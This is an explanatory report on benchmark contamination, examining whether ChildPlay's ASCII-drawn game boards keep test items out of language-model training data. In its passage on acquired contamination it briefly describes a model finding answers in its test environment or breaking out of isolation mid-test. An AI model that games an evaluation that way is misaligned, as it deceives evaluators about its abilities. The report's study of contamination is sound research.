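# Writing game boards as ASCII text to keep language-model benchmarks out of training data

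## How test items reach training data

A benchmark is a set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to measure language models' abilities. Some benchmarks consist of board games and puzzles, and a few of those show each position as a small grid of keyboard characters rather than as a picture. ChildPlay, one of these, argues that this format minimises contamination, which occurs when information about the answers reaches a model by some route other than the ability under test. Whether this is right depends partly on what models train on and how test items get into that data.

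Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, break a benchmark into three parts: the prompts, the expected outputs, and a scoring function that compares the model's outputs with the expected ones. An item is one prompt with its correct answer. HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, has 164 items, each asking for a short Python function. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to "standardized tests". Exam boards write new papers every year, but most benchmarks stay the same for years and sit on the open internet, questions and answers together, so that other researchers can check the results.

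### What a pretraining corpus contains

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing called its pretraining corpus. Most of the natural text in this corpus comes from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages and gives the copies away, put 2.14 billion pages into its August 2026 archive alone. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) lists nine open corpora derived from Common Crawl's archives and traces the web portions of GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM to the same archives.

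*CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline for cleaning twelve years of raw Common Crawl pages, but none of its steps targets test questions. Software strips out footers and advertisements, and a classifier keeps only the English pages. Removing exact duplicates then cuts 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and a blacklist of spam and adult sites leaves 39.1 billion. A page of solved exam problems would pass all of these steps because it is tidy, on-topic English.

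Language models are trained on more than web pages. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published its training data and methods with *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six models. Four of the models share a corpus of about 22 trillion tokens (a token is a chunk of one or more characters that a model reads as a single unit). Besides web crawls, the corpus contains Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, scientific papers, patents, source code and text in 17 languages. About 10 trillion of the tokens are synthetic, mostly written by other language models.

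Code collections also contain more than code. GitHub, the site where programmers share their projects, hosts many benchmarks, and some of its other content is collected along with the programs. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that StarCoderData contains 783 GB of programs, 54 GB of GitHub discussion threads, and 32 GB of records of changes to GitHub projects.

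### The routes in

The most obvious route is the benchmark's own repository. Its creators post the files, and a crawler copies the questions along with their answers. Developers can blacklist such repositories. *MidTool* (2026), a training set for models that use software tools, did this for its code data. The paper notes that the blacklist doesn't block copies from web pages, PDFs or model-written text. A check of those other sources flagged fewer than 20 passages, all false alarms, but it could catch only near-verbatim copies.

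Test items can also reach training data through web pages that quote or solve them, such as blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran web searches for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam spanning 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, the top results contained both a substantial part of the question's wording and the correct answer. Search results can differ from a model's training data, so this figure measures how exposed the questions are, not how many of them any particular model has trained on.

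Developers also reuse each other's datasets, and a dataset can include the test portion of a benchmark by mistake. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues found that the training data of Olmo 3 contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic-grid puzzles. The Olmo team had reported results on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error. The researchers could search for the test items because Olmo's training data is public. Outsiders can't run the same search on most commercial models.

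Synthetic data is the hardest route to police. A developer who wants a million practice problems will often give a model existing problems to imitate, and if these include test items, the model produces disguised copies of them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes finding paraphrases, translations and other derivatives of benchmark content in post-training data, the curated examples used to tune a model after pretraining. The Nemotron team checked the data against 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 samples. These made up only about 0.09% of the data but matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6% of those checked, which is the figure that matters for a test score.

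The K2 Team scanned its own corpus and found that matches were similarly uneven across tests. It removed 197,149 matching documents, which made up at most 0.026% of any dataset, and 84.6% of them involved MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had no matches. A test's fame and age probably explain much of the difference, although the scan would have missed paraphrased or translated items.

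### One board, two models

ASCII, the American Standard Code for Information Interchange, assigns numbers to 128 characters. Ninety-five of them are printable: the letters, digits, punctuation marks and space of a basic English keyboard. ASCII encoding here means writing a task in those characters alone. A game of noughts and crosses, with a full stop for each empty square, might look like this:

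```
X.O
.X.
O..
```

A person sees the three-by-three board as a square, but the model receives a single sequence of eleven characters (nine squares and two line breaks), which a program called a tokenizer has already split into tokens. The tokenizer for the larger *K2-Horizon* models has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, built by merging characters that often occur together, so a common word is usually one token. The row "X.O" might be one, two or three tokens, depending on the tokenizer, and the token boundaries need not line up with the squares.

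Suppose the board is a test item, with squares numbered from 1 at the top left to 9 at the bottom right, and the question is which square wins for X, who moves next. The answer is 9, which completes the diagonal. One model checks the lines, finds the diagonal and writes "9". A second model, whose pretraining corpus included this board with the answer printed underneath, also writes "9". The scoring function only compares each reply with the stored answer, so it gives both models a point.

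A quarter turn clockwise would separate them:

```
O.X
.X.
..O
```

Suppose two models both give 9 as X's winning move on a tic-tac-toe board, one by checking the lines and the other from memory. If the board is changed so that O occupies 9 and X wins at 7, the first model checks the lines again and gets it right, while the second is wrong if it repeats "9". The benchmark contains only the original board, so the two models still get the same score. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, illustrate the problem with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one of whom had seen the answer key.

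Some models can recite nearly all of a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four base models, which are models released with little or no training after pretraining. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, continued with other items from the same test, in order and with their solutions, though none of these were in its input. Over many runs, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, including a misspelling of "example" in the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

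When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. The lower score probably understates ERNIE's ability, because a model may well be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points, so a model can score well without relying on leaked items. Contamination can still lead developers to abandon a benchmark. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI cites training leakage and flawed tests as reasons for dropping what had been a standard measure of programming ability.

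### Five types of contamination

Removing copied questions from training data eliminates only some contamination. Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by which remedy fails against it, and they first divide it by when the model receives the information. Contamination during training is direct if the information concerns the test item itself, derivative if it concerns the material behind the item, temporal if it concerns a later event that settled the answer, and distributional if it concerns the general pattern the item follows. Contamination that occurs while the model is taking the test is called acquired.

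In direct contamination, the training corpus contains the board and its answer, as it did for the second model above. The remedy is to keep items out of the training data, either by never releasing them or by finding and deleting the copies. A held-back test set is one that the benchmark's owner never publishes and uses only to score models. A canary string is a unique marker that authors put in benchmark files so that developers can filter those files out, or so that others can detect that a model trained on them.

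Derivative contamination can occur even when the test items are secret. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics benchmark written from published case reports, which any web crawl will contain. A chess equivalent would be an unpublished set of endgame positions drawn from a well-known manual. Keeping the test private does not help here, since the manual is already public. Tracking where each item came from does help, as does writing items whose answer no single source states.

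Temporal contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the outcome of an event it is asked to predict, so the model can recall the answer instead of forecasting it. For example, asking who will win a chess tournament tests forecasting only if the training data stops before the final. An overlap filter, which removes training documents that share long sequences of text with known test items, will not catch this problem because the question can be new. Test writers can avoid it by asking about matters still unsettled at the model's training cutoff, though outsiders usually have to take the developer's word for that date. Fixed game positions mostly avoid the problem because the winning square in a given noughts and crosses position does not change over time.

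Distributional contamination is a subtler problem, in which the item is new but its type is so common in the training data that the model can bypass the intended reasoning. Noughts and crosses is an obvious candidate because many web pages explain how to play it. The remedy is to change names or numbers or add irrelevant details while preserving the reasoning, or to create new items with a published program that generates them on demand, and then to report how much the score changes. Angulo and colleagues treat a change beyond chance variation as evidence of distributional contamination, but not proof.

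Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not trained on. It did not improve on a separate set of detective puzzles. The model seems to have learned patterns specific to MuSR rather than a broader skill, but the detective puzzles are a weak comparison because it scored near chance on them before this training.

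In acquired contamination, the model gets the answer during the test. It may find the answer in a file left in the test environment or on a web page, or it may break out of its isolation to get it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) notes that answers posted in papers, blog posts and GitHub issues can turn up in a model's search results mid-test. In chess, a model with web access could look up the position in an online database. Evaluators can clean the environment, cut the network connection and read the transcripts. Angulo and colleagues propose only outside monitoring as a defence against a break-out. A model that receives a board as text and has no tools cannot get answers in any of these ways.

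Published scores rarely come with enough information to tell which types of contamination apply. Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers check benchmark papers, developers' reports and third-party evaluations for statements about each type. Of the 38 documents in the final count, 5% fully reported their controls against direct contamination and none addressed all five types. The readers often disagreed, particularly about when the acquired type applies, so the categories do not yet allow precise measurement.

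### Reformatted items still count

The distinction between direct and derivative contamination matters most for boards written in ASCII. Angulo and colleagues call contamination direct if holding out the benchmark would have prevented the exposure, whatever form the item had when it entered the corpus. Direct contamination therefore includes verbatim copies, partial paraphrases, translations and reformatted versions.

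Suppose a blogger takes the first board above and writes that X holds the top-left corner and the centre, O holds the top-right and bottom-left corners, and X wins at the bottom right. The post contains no row of the grid, so a search for "X.O" would not find it. It is still direct contamination, because the blogger got the item from the benchmark. Angulo and colleagues support the rule with an earlier experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model, small for its time, performed as well as GPT-4 after training on rephrased test items.

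Chen and colleagues count reworded test items as contamination, but they report that this is still debated because it is hard to tell whether a model that answers a reworded question is recalling or reasoning.

The conversion can also run the other way, for example if a benchmark author retypes chess puzzles from published books as ASCII grids. The grids would be new to the web, but the puzzles and their solutions would not, and withholding the benchmark would not remove the books from the training corpus. By the same rule, this is derivative contamination, and the new notation makes the overlap harder for a filter to detect. Experiments would be needed to show how much a model can use a solution it learned in a different notation.

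## The proposal: ChildPlay's games written as plain text

*Evaluating Large Language Models Beyond Textual Understanding with ChildPlay* (Carvalho, Knap and Pollice, 2024) introduced a set of six small games and puzzles for testing language models. The researchers, who worked at a chemistry institute at the University of Groningen, chose games that require strategy and spatial reasoning because they think an AI system needs both to solve chemistry problems. The scores below come from the paper's February 2025 revision.

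### Six games in three kinds of text

ChildPlay's games include the familiar Tic-Tac-Toe (noughts and crosses), Connect Four and Battleship. A program gives the model the rules, shows it the current board as a text drawing and asks for a move. The Tic-Tac-Toe board has lines between the squares, and its rows and columns are numbered from 0, so the reply "1 1" means the centre. In Connect Four, full stops mark the empty squares and the reply is a single column number. The board is seven squares high, one more than usual.

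In Battleship, each player guesses where the other has hidden ships on a five-by-five grid. An X marks a hit, an O marks a miss and a tilde marks a square nobody has tried. Partway through a game, a model's record of its guesses might look like this:

```
~ ~ ~ O ~
~ X X ~ ~
~ ~ ~ ~ ~
O ~ ~ ~ ~
~ ~ ~ ~ O
```

The ships lie horizontally, so if this one is longer than two squares, the rest of it must be just to the left or right of the hits.

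The shape game uses a matrix of 0s in which some have become 1s. A small triangle would look like this:

```
0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 0 0 0
0 0 1 1 1 0 0
0 1 1 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The model picks from four answers: circle, rectangle, triangle and cross. The program only ever draws the last three.

In the fifth game, LEGO Connect Language, which Carvalho and colleagues invented, the model gets a list of bricks instead of a drawing. Every brick is four studs long, and the list gives each one's horizontal position, layer and colour. A structure is valid if no bricks overlap and all of them connect through their pegs. With the colours left out, (0,0), (4,0), (2,1) is valid because two bricks lie end to end and a third sits on top, holding them together. The list (0,0), (4,0), (8,0) is invalid because the three bricks lie in a row and touch without connecting. In one task the model judges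 whether a structure is valid, and in another it produces a valid structure.

In the last game, Guess-the-SMILES, the model is given a molecule drawn in keyboard characters and has to convert it to SMILES, a standard notation for writing a molecule as a single line of text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO.

In ChildPlay, "ASCII" covers three kinds of text: drawings for the board games and molecules, matrices of numbers for the shapes, and lists of coordinates for the LEGO bricks. The model receives a drawing or matrix as one long sequence, so it has to work out which characters sit above one another. A coordinate list gives the positions directly and looks much like ordinary program data.

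### How the models scored

All the tasks are zero-shot, meaning the prompt explains the task but gives no solved examples. In the board games, the model moves first against an opponent that picks legal moves at random, and an illegal move loses the game. Carvalho and colleagues tested four OpenAI models at four temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is.

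These are the best scores each model reached at any temperature, in per cent:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship (games won) | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe (games won) | 53 | 77 | 92 | 61 |
| Connect Four (games won) | 76 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Shapes (correct) | 37 | 92 | 97 | 52 |
| LEGO, judging structures (correct) | 50 | 51 | 75 | 57 |
| LEGO, producing structures (valid) | 1 | 2 | 36 | 6 |
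| Guess-the-SMILES (accuracy) | 1.3 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 3.4 |

The table shows what kinds of behaviour ChildPlay rewards, but not what current models can do, because the tested models date from 2023 and 2024. It also overstates the four models' performance somewhat because it uses the best of four temperatures. GPT-4o-mini, for example, won 61% of its Tic-Tac-Toe games at a temperature of 1 but only 10% at 0.

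Several of the scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. In Tic-Tac-Toe, a first player who chooses empty squares at random beats a random opponent about 58% of the time, so GPT-3.5's 53% is worse than random play. Illegal moves account for some of its losses. A program that plays perfectly won 99.6% of its games against the random opponent. In the LEGO judging task, half the structures are valid, so a model that always gave the same reply would score 50%, which is exactly what GPT-4 scored at three of the four temperatures.

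Accuracy for Guess-the-SMILES excludes replies that are not valid SMILES strings. GPT-4o got five of 100 molecules right at temperatures of both 0 and 1.5, but its accuracy rose from 5.1% to 5.7% because more of its replies were invalid at the higher temperature.

Connect Four is the most instructive case. The models favoured the middle column, even when it was full. Suppose that a player ignores the board completely and names the middle column every turn. The random opponent drops a piece there with probability 1/7, so the player completes four in a row without interruption with probability (6/7)³, or about 63%. Since the column is seven squares high, a block on the opponent's first or second turn still leaves room for four more pieces above it. Adding these two cases gives:

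(6/7)³ + (1/7)(6/7)³ + (6/7)(1/7)(6/7)³ ≈ 0.80

This ignores the rare games in which the random opponent gets four in a row first. GPT-4 and GPT-4o won 80% of their games at best and GPT-4o-mini won 79%, almost exactly what the blind player would get. These win rates give no reason to think that the models were reading the board, though they don't prove that the models were ignoring it.

Carvalho and colleagues also asked the models how to play well, and GPT-4 recommended starting in the centre column. This is standard advice, and a model that had learned it from its training data could use it to win 80% of its games without any of the reasoning that the game is meant to test. That would be distributional contamination, and drawing the board in unusual symbols would not prevent it, because the blind player never looks at the symbols.

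### The claim and the argument behind it

Carvalho and colleagues make the contamination claim in a single sentence of the introduction: "All games are ASCII-encoded to minimize dataset contamination". They don't explain how the encoding would do this.

It can't be the character set alone. Most English text consists almost entirely of ASCII characters, including the rules in ChildPlay's own prompts. So does HumanEval, the programming benchmark that one Baidu model could recite nearly in full. The argument has to be that drawing a position in symbols, or listing it as coordinates, is an unusual way to present a game. Spelled out, it seems to need four premises:

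1. Game positions written in this way are rare in the data on which models train.
2. A model can't apply to these boards what it has learned about the same games from other sources, such as strategy guides, recorded games and game-playing programs.
3. The positions stay rare in training data after the benchmark is public.
4. The text format doesn't itself make a game much harder or easier, so the score reflects how well the model plays.

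If text boards are rare and stay rare, a model is unlikely to have memorised a particular board with its answer, which rules out most direct contamination. Rarity doesn't help against derivative or distributional contamination. Ruling those out requires the second premise, that knowledge doesn't carry over from one notation to another. The fourth premise doesn't concern contamination, but without it a low score could just mean that the model had trouble reading the grid.

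The word "minimize" allows a more modest reading, that a text board is less exposed to contamination than an ordinary question in English. This is easier to believe because it requires only that some of the relevant knowledge fail to carry over from one notation to another. But the size of that loss matters, and someone would have to measure it.

### The evidence offered

Carvalho and colleagues didn't test for contamination. They could hardly have searched the training data, since OpenAI doesn't publish it, but they could have given the models the same positions as drawings and as sentences and compared the answers. They could also have rotated the boards to see whether the models still found the winning squares, or tried to get the models to continue a ChildPlay prompt from memory.

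ChildPlay's introduction warns in general terms that contamination can make benchmarks meaningless and that training sets are often untraceable. It adds that searching for overlapping text fails to account for context and synonyms. Encoding a game as ASCII only makes such overlap harder to find, as retyping chess puzzles from a book would.

One of the two citations for this claim is to an earlier study of Tic-Tac-Toe, Liga and Pasetto's *Testing spatial reasoning of Large Language Models* (2023). They used a board made of ASCII characters, but they don't discuss contamination. They chose it because they wanted a task in which the information is spatial, which they expected to be hard for models trained on sequences of text. Their longer-term aim was to watch for features associated with consciousness, such as a model keeping track of its own state and the state of the world.

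Each of their games began with a numbered grid, which the model had to imitate:

```
1 | 2 | 3
---------
4 | 5 | 6
---------
7 | 8 | 9
```

The opponent, which moved first, was minimax, an algorithm that looks ahead through the possible replies and picks the move with the best worst-case outcome. After every move, the model had to list the winning lines still open to each side. Liga and Pasetto reasoned that if models used this information, those with more accurate lists should survive longer, but they found no such correlation.

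They tried seven models, but only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude-2 followed the instructions well enough to play. These three played four games each on the three-by-three board and lost all of them except one, which Claude-2 drew. A draw is the best possible result against minimax, whereas ChildPlay's opponent moves at random, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

Liga and Pasetto also noticed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to choose the same square again when a reply was regenerated or the prompt was reworded. A memorised response to the position would produce this pattern, but so would any stable preference, such as one for the centre. Liga and Pasetto left open which explanation was correct. They also planned to try other ways of encoding the grid, because GPT-4 had done better on a different set of puzzles when the data was in a single row. They treated the encoding as something that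 affected the task's difficulty, rather than as a way to keep the task out of training data.

### Doubts within the paper

Some of what Carvalho and colleagues report is hard to reconcile with their claim. They suspect that the shape game, on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o got their highest scores (92% and 97%), may overlap with the models' training data. If they are right, encoding did not keep the task new, and the overlap could help explain the high scores.

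The models also had prior knowledge of the board games. When asked, all four could explain the tasks, produce valid board states and describe good strategy. GPT-3.5 described Connect Four as played on a six-by-seven grid, which is the standard board but not the one ChildPlay uses, so it was evidently relying on its training data. Producing valid boards is weaker evidence of prior knowledge, because a model might have worked out how to draw them from the rules rather than seen many of them in training.

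Carvalho and colleagues also tried some smaller models informally, and the replies suggest that these models may have seen Tic-Tac-Toe in program code and grids drawn as text. Given the Tic-Tac-Toe prompt, TinyLlama began writing a Python function for playing the game, and Falcon-7B-Instruct also offered Python code. A very small Llama model produced a row of plus signs and dashes, like the border of a text table. None of these replies is a sensible move, and a handful of failed replies can't show how common such material is in training data.

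According to an earlier version of the paper, BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models, already included chess, Sudoku and ASCII recognition tasks, so text drawings had appeared in published tests before ChildPlay. Carvalho and colleagues proposed adding ChildPlay to BIG-bench.

Both versions of the ChildPlay paper also describe precautions that would be unnecessary if the ASCII encoding were enough to prevent contamination. The 2024 version planned a held-back test set. The 2025 version withholds the source code of Guess-the-SMILES to prevent future models from overfitting to it, or learning the quirks of the test instead of the underlying skill. Guess-the-SMILES uses ASCII drawings like the board games do, and its drawings are probably among the least familiar in the suite. However, anyone can request drawings and submit answers through a public website, so the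 source code is secret but some of its output is not.

This isn't quite a contradiction, because encoding might keep a benchmark from resembling data that models have already seen, while secrecy keeps it out of the data that later models will be trained on. But it does suggest that Carvalho and colleagues don't rely on the third premise, that text boards stay rare after publication.

Changing the notation does not protect ChildPlay's LEGO construction task from memorisation, because one stored answer is correct every time the task asks for the same number of bricks. The prompt asks for any valid arrangement of a given number of bricks, and the earlier experiments used three. The paper's appendix prints several valid three-brick arrangements, including (0,0), (2,1), (4,2), which forms a small staircase. A model trained on the paper could repeat that list, with colours added, and get full marks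 on every three-brick question without understanding how the bricks connect.

### What the design does achieve

ChildPlay is better defended against contamination than its one sentence on ASCII suggests, because its prompts include the rules. Carvalho and colleagues consider this critical for testing whether a model can generalise from instructions. A model that has never seen a game gets the same description as one that has seen it thousands of times. This narrows the gap between them, particularly in the LEGO game, where the prompt defines connection and overlap and so contains everything needed to judge a structure. The rules help less in Connect Four, because they don't include strategy, such as the value of starting in the centre column.

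Some of the material is new in content as well as notation. Nobody could have published a guide to LEGO Connect Language before the language existed. It uses familiar elements, coordinates and stacked bricks, but a model can't look up whether a particular structure satisfies this game's rules. Guess-the-SMILES is only partly new. SMILES is an established notation, and all four models could explain it and manipulate molecules written in it. But they probably hadn't been trained to translate text drawings of molecules into SMILES, and their accuracy never exceeded 6.4%.

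The earlier version of the paper also argues that playing a game tests more than explaining it does. The results give this some support. All four models could describe sound strategy for Tic-Tac-Toe, but even GPT-4o fell short of perfect play against an opponent making random moves. This gap could mean that knowledge from prose doesn't fully carry over to a text board, but it is equally consistent with the models having trouble reading the board.

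Contamination also threatens the paper's main conclusion much less than the benchmark's future use. Carvalho and colleagues conclude that these GPT models generalise poorly in strategy and spatial reasoning. Contamination would normally raise scores, so it can't easily explain why the models lost nearly every game of Battleship or failed to produce valid LEGO structures. Whether the ASCII encoding prevents contamination matters only where a model does well, as GPT-4o did on shapes and Tic-Tac-Toe, and it would matter far more if a later model did well on everything.

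*Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (2024) presents a different grid-game benchmark, which uses Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four and Gomoku (five in a row). It describes all three games as solved, meaning that from any position one can predict who will win if both sides play perfectly. The correct answers for such games exist independently of any benchmark, whatever notation it uses.

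*TTT-Bench* (2025) claims to avoid contamination by using new questions rather than an unusual format. It has four games in the style of Tic-Tac-Toe, including the ordinary game and one won by placing four stones at the corners of a square. A program generates positions for each game and works out the best moves, so the benchmark's owners can replace old questions at any time. A model can still do well on generated positions by relying on familiar habits, and ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe has few different boards.

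ChildPlay also uses generators, which place the ships at random, build random LEGO structures and draw new shapes. The opponent's random moves make each board game play out differently. This randomness makes it harder to memorise a whole game in advance, and it would work just as well if the boards were pictures.

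## How likely a text board is to be in the training data already

ChildPlay's claim depends first on text boards being rare in training data. A board might be rare because the game has too many positions for any corpus to contain more than a small fraction of them, or because few people write positions in that notation. Only the second reason supports using ASCII, since a game has the same number of positions whether they are shown as text or as pictures.

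### Counting the positions

Tic-Tac-Toe has very few positions. Each of the nine squares can hold an X, an O or nothing, which makes 3⁹ = 19,683 grids. Most of these can't occur in a real game, because the players take turns and stop as soon as one of them wins. That leaves 5,478 positions, or 765 if rotations and reflections count as the same position.

A model playing ChildPlay can meet even fewer. It always moves first, so on its turn both sides have the same number of marks on the board, from none to four each. Counting only unfinished games, the number of such positions is:

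1 + 72 + 756 + 1,372 + 222 = 2,423

In 222 of the unfinished tic-tac-toe positions, only one square is empty, so only one move is possible. A text file listing all 5,478 positions, with a best move for each unfinished one, would take up less than 100 kilobytes.

If a corpus contains N boards picked at random from a game with M positions, the chance that it includes any particular position is about 1 − e^(−N/M). For 20,000 Tic-Tac-Toe boards, roughly the number in 3,000 printed games, the chance is 97%.

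Connect Four has far more positions, with 4,531,985,219,092 on the standard board and more on ChildPlay's board, which has an extra row. A corpus with a million randomly chosen Connect Four boards would have about a one in 4.5 million chance of containing a given position.

That calculation treats all positions as equally likely, but every game starts from the same empty board. Only seven boards are possible after one move and 49 after two. All of these could easily be in a model's training data, while a mid-game position against a random opponent probably appears nowhere else.

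The number of possible grids can also be far larger than the number of test items. A 15-by-15 matrix of 0s and 1s, like those in ChildPlay's shape game, has 2²²⁵ possible fillings, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷, but nearly all of them look like random noise. The matrix has room for only 14,400 upright rectangles, including 1,240 squares, and a developer could generate all 14,400 in seconds.

### Changing the symbols

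A benchmark can make a small game look larger by varying its symbols. Choosing three of ASCII's 94 printable characters other than the space to stand for X, O and an empty square gives 94 × 93 × 92 = 804,264 sets of symbols. Combined with the 5,478 Tic-Tac-Toe positions, they produce up to 4.4 billion different grids. With "&" for X, "7" for O and "=" for an empty square, the noughts and crosses board from the start of this report becomes:

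```
&=7
=&=
7==
```

This exact grid is unlikely to be in any corpus. If a benchmark picked new symbols for every question, a model could rarely answer by recalling an identical string, although it might still recognise the game.

In *Show, Don't Tell* (2024), the first version of the ChildPlay paper, the Connect Four prompt uses X for the model's pieces and O for its opponent's. Most people would choose these symbols, so ChildPlay gets no benefit from the other 804,263 possible sets of symbols. The layout still varies a little from board to board, because one author may draw lines between the squares and another may number the columns. Such differences can keep a search for an exact match from finding a similar board, but they don't make the board unfamiliar to a model.

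### Text boards already online

People can easily underestimate how much text art the web contains. In an online discussion of GPT-4o, one participant had given the model the top four lines of the words "Forty Three" drawn in large letters with keyboard characters. The participant thought the model knew what the letters spelled but couldn't put it into ordinary words. A sceptic replied that the model had ignored the input and reproduced a memorised drawing.

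The experimenter then gave a harder case, in which the model had correctly completed "BREAKFAST" rather than "BRFAFAST", even though E and F look identical in the top four lines of the test font. It seemed unlikely that the model had memorised that word in exactly that font. The sceptic disagreed, because the lettering came from a free website that had been running for over 17 years. The experimenter searched for the word, found a very similar drawing and conceded the point.

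Finding a drawing online doesn't prove that GPT-4o had trained on it. But a follow-up test supported the sceptic. Given the start of "PREFAB", a word less likely to be found in large letters, the model wrote "PREE". The experimenter concluded that GPT-4o had learned the shapes of the letters but probably didn't connect them with English words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet later passed both of the similar checks that the experimenter tried, so memorisation may not explain what other models can do.

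The sceptic's more important point for game boards is that most text art comes without a label or explanation. A Tic-Tac-Toe board shown without the best move teaches a model what such boards look like but doesn't reveal the answer.

Some game data comes with answers. In 1995, the computer scientist John Tromp released a data set of Connect Four positions that lists each square as x, o or b (for blank) and gives the result of perfect play. In 2025, another programmer released a table of results for the whole standard game. *15 puzzle*, a data set on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, stores each board of the sliding-tile puzzle as a list of 16 entries, with a shortest solution of three to 15 moves. Its page links to a small Qwen model whose name indicates that it was fine-tuned on these puzzles.

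Developers can change symbols too. One public training set of grid puzzles includes rotated copies in which the numbers for the ten colours are swapped. Its makers presumably wanted models to learn the pattern instead of the particular symbols, but the set therefore also contains boards in unusual notation.

Benchmark papers add more examples. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* describes 280 games of Tic-Tac-Toe in which the models received the board as a list and 280 in which they received it as a text "illustration". A finished game passes through five to nine boards after the empty one, so transcripts of a tournament this size could contain a good share of the game's possible positions.

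Program code is probably the most common source of text boards in training data. One of ChildPlay's prompts led TinyLlama to start writing a Tic-Tac-Toe program, which many beginners have written. Such programs usually contain a template for drawing the board and a check for three in a row, but they rarely list particular positions with their best moves. Training on them therefore makes the notation familiar to a model without leaking many benchmark items.

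Measuring how likely a text board is to be in training data requires searching a corpus. A researcher could search Olmo 3's public training data for three-line blocks of Xs, Os and blanks, and count how many have a best move written nearby. None of the four benchmark papers discussed below reports such a search.

### Relying on a large number of positions

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) introduced a benchmark of six video games, including four grid games (Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban). A program can convert their boards into a text table with entries such as "Box at (2,3)". The paper argues that these four games have negligible overlap with training data because they have "combinatorial state spaces".

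The works the paper cites show that Sokoban, Tetris and Candy Crush are mathematically hard, meaning that no known method solves large versions of them quickly. This doesn't establish how likely a board is to be in the training data, because a hard game can still have published solutions to the particular levels a benchmark uses.

A large number of possible test items makes a chance match with the training data unlikely, but it doesn't prevent the items from being copied into that data. So many short programming exercises are possible that two people would almost never write the same 164 that make up HumanEval. Baidu's ERNIE model could still reproduce nearly all of them, presumably because its training data contained copies.

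The argument is therefore stronger for some of the four games than for others. In Tetris and 2048, new pieces arrive at random, so two playthroughs soon diverge and a memorised sequence of moves becomes useless. Sokoban has no randomness once a level begins, so a model that has memorised the solution to a well-known level can repeat it without reading the board.

*LMGAME-BENCH* tested for contamination in its other two games. For Super Mario Bros, the researchers shuffled frames from the first level and asked the models to put them in order. A few models did moderately well, but their success at this had little relation to how well they played. For Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama told mostly through dialogue, the researchers compared the models' output with transcripts fans had posted online. The models whose output was closest to the transcripts tended to score highest.

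The relationship disappeared after the researchers masked the names in Ace Attorney, reworded the text and required the models to reason before answering. This suggests memory had affected the original scores. Dialogue is easier to memorise than a series of boards, so the grid games may well be less contaminated, but *LMGAME-BENCH* reports no equivalent test for them.

### Relying on unpublished solutions

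Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, gives a different reason to expect little contamination, which is that people rarely publish the solutions. The benchmark uses pencil puzzles such as Sudoku, in which the solver fills in, shades or connects squares according to fixed rules. Waugh collected 62,231 puzzles of 94 varieties from puzz.link, a Japanese community site, and used a solving program to check that each had exactly one solution.

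The test set contains 300 of these puzzles, 15 from each of 20 varieties. Within each variety, five need few moves, five need a moderate number and five need many. The model receives the board as ASCII text, the rules and a solved example, and replies with a list of mouse clicks and drags. A program checks the finished board against the rules.

Waugh doesn't count the ASCII format as protection. Community members share puzzles as web links that encode the starting position, and these links may well be in training data. But members consider it bad manners to post solutions, so a model is much less likely to have seen the answers. This argument is more precise than ChildPlay's because it concerns the answers, which are the part of an item that would give a model an advantage.

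Waugh tested 51 models in two ways. In the single-attempt test, a model had to give the complete solution at once. In the interactive test, it could make moves, ask which rules it had broken and start again. The leading results at the benchmark's launch in March 2026 were as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Single attempt | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, maximum reasoning effort | 27.0 | 56.0 |
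| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 0.3 | 30.0 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the single-attempt test used all 300 puzzles, while the interactive test used 84 for the first three models and 30 for the last. GPT-5.2's single-attempt score also understates its ability, because 35% of its requests failed before it gave an answer, apparently due to a server time limit. The table shows results at launch, and newer models have come out since.

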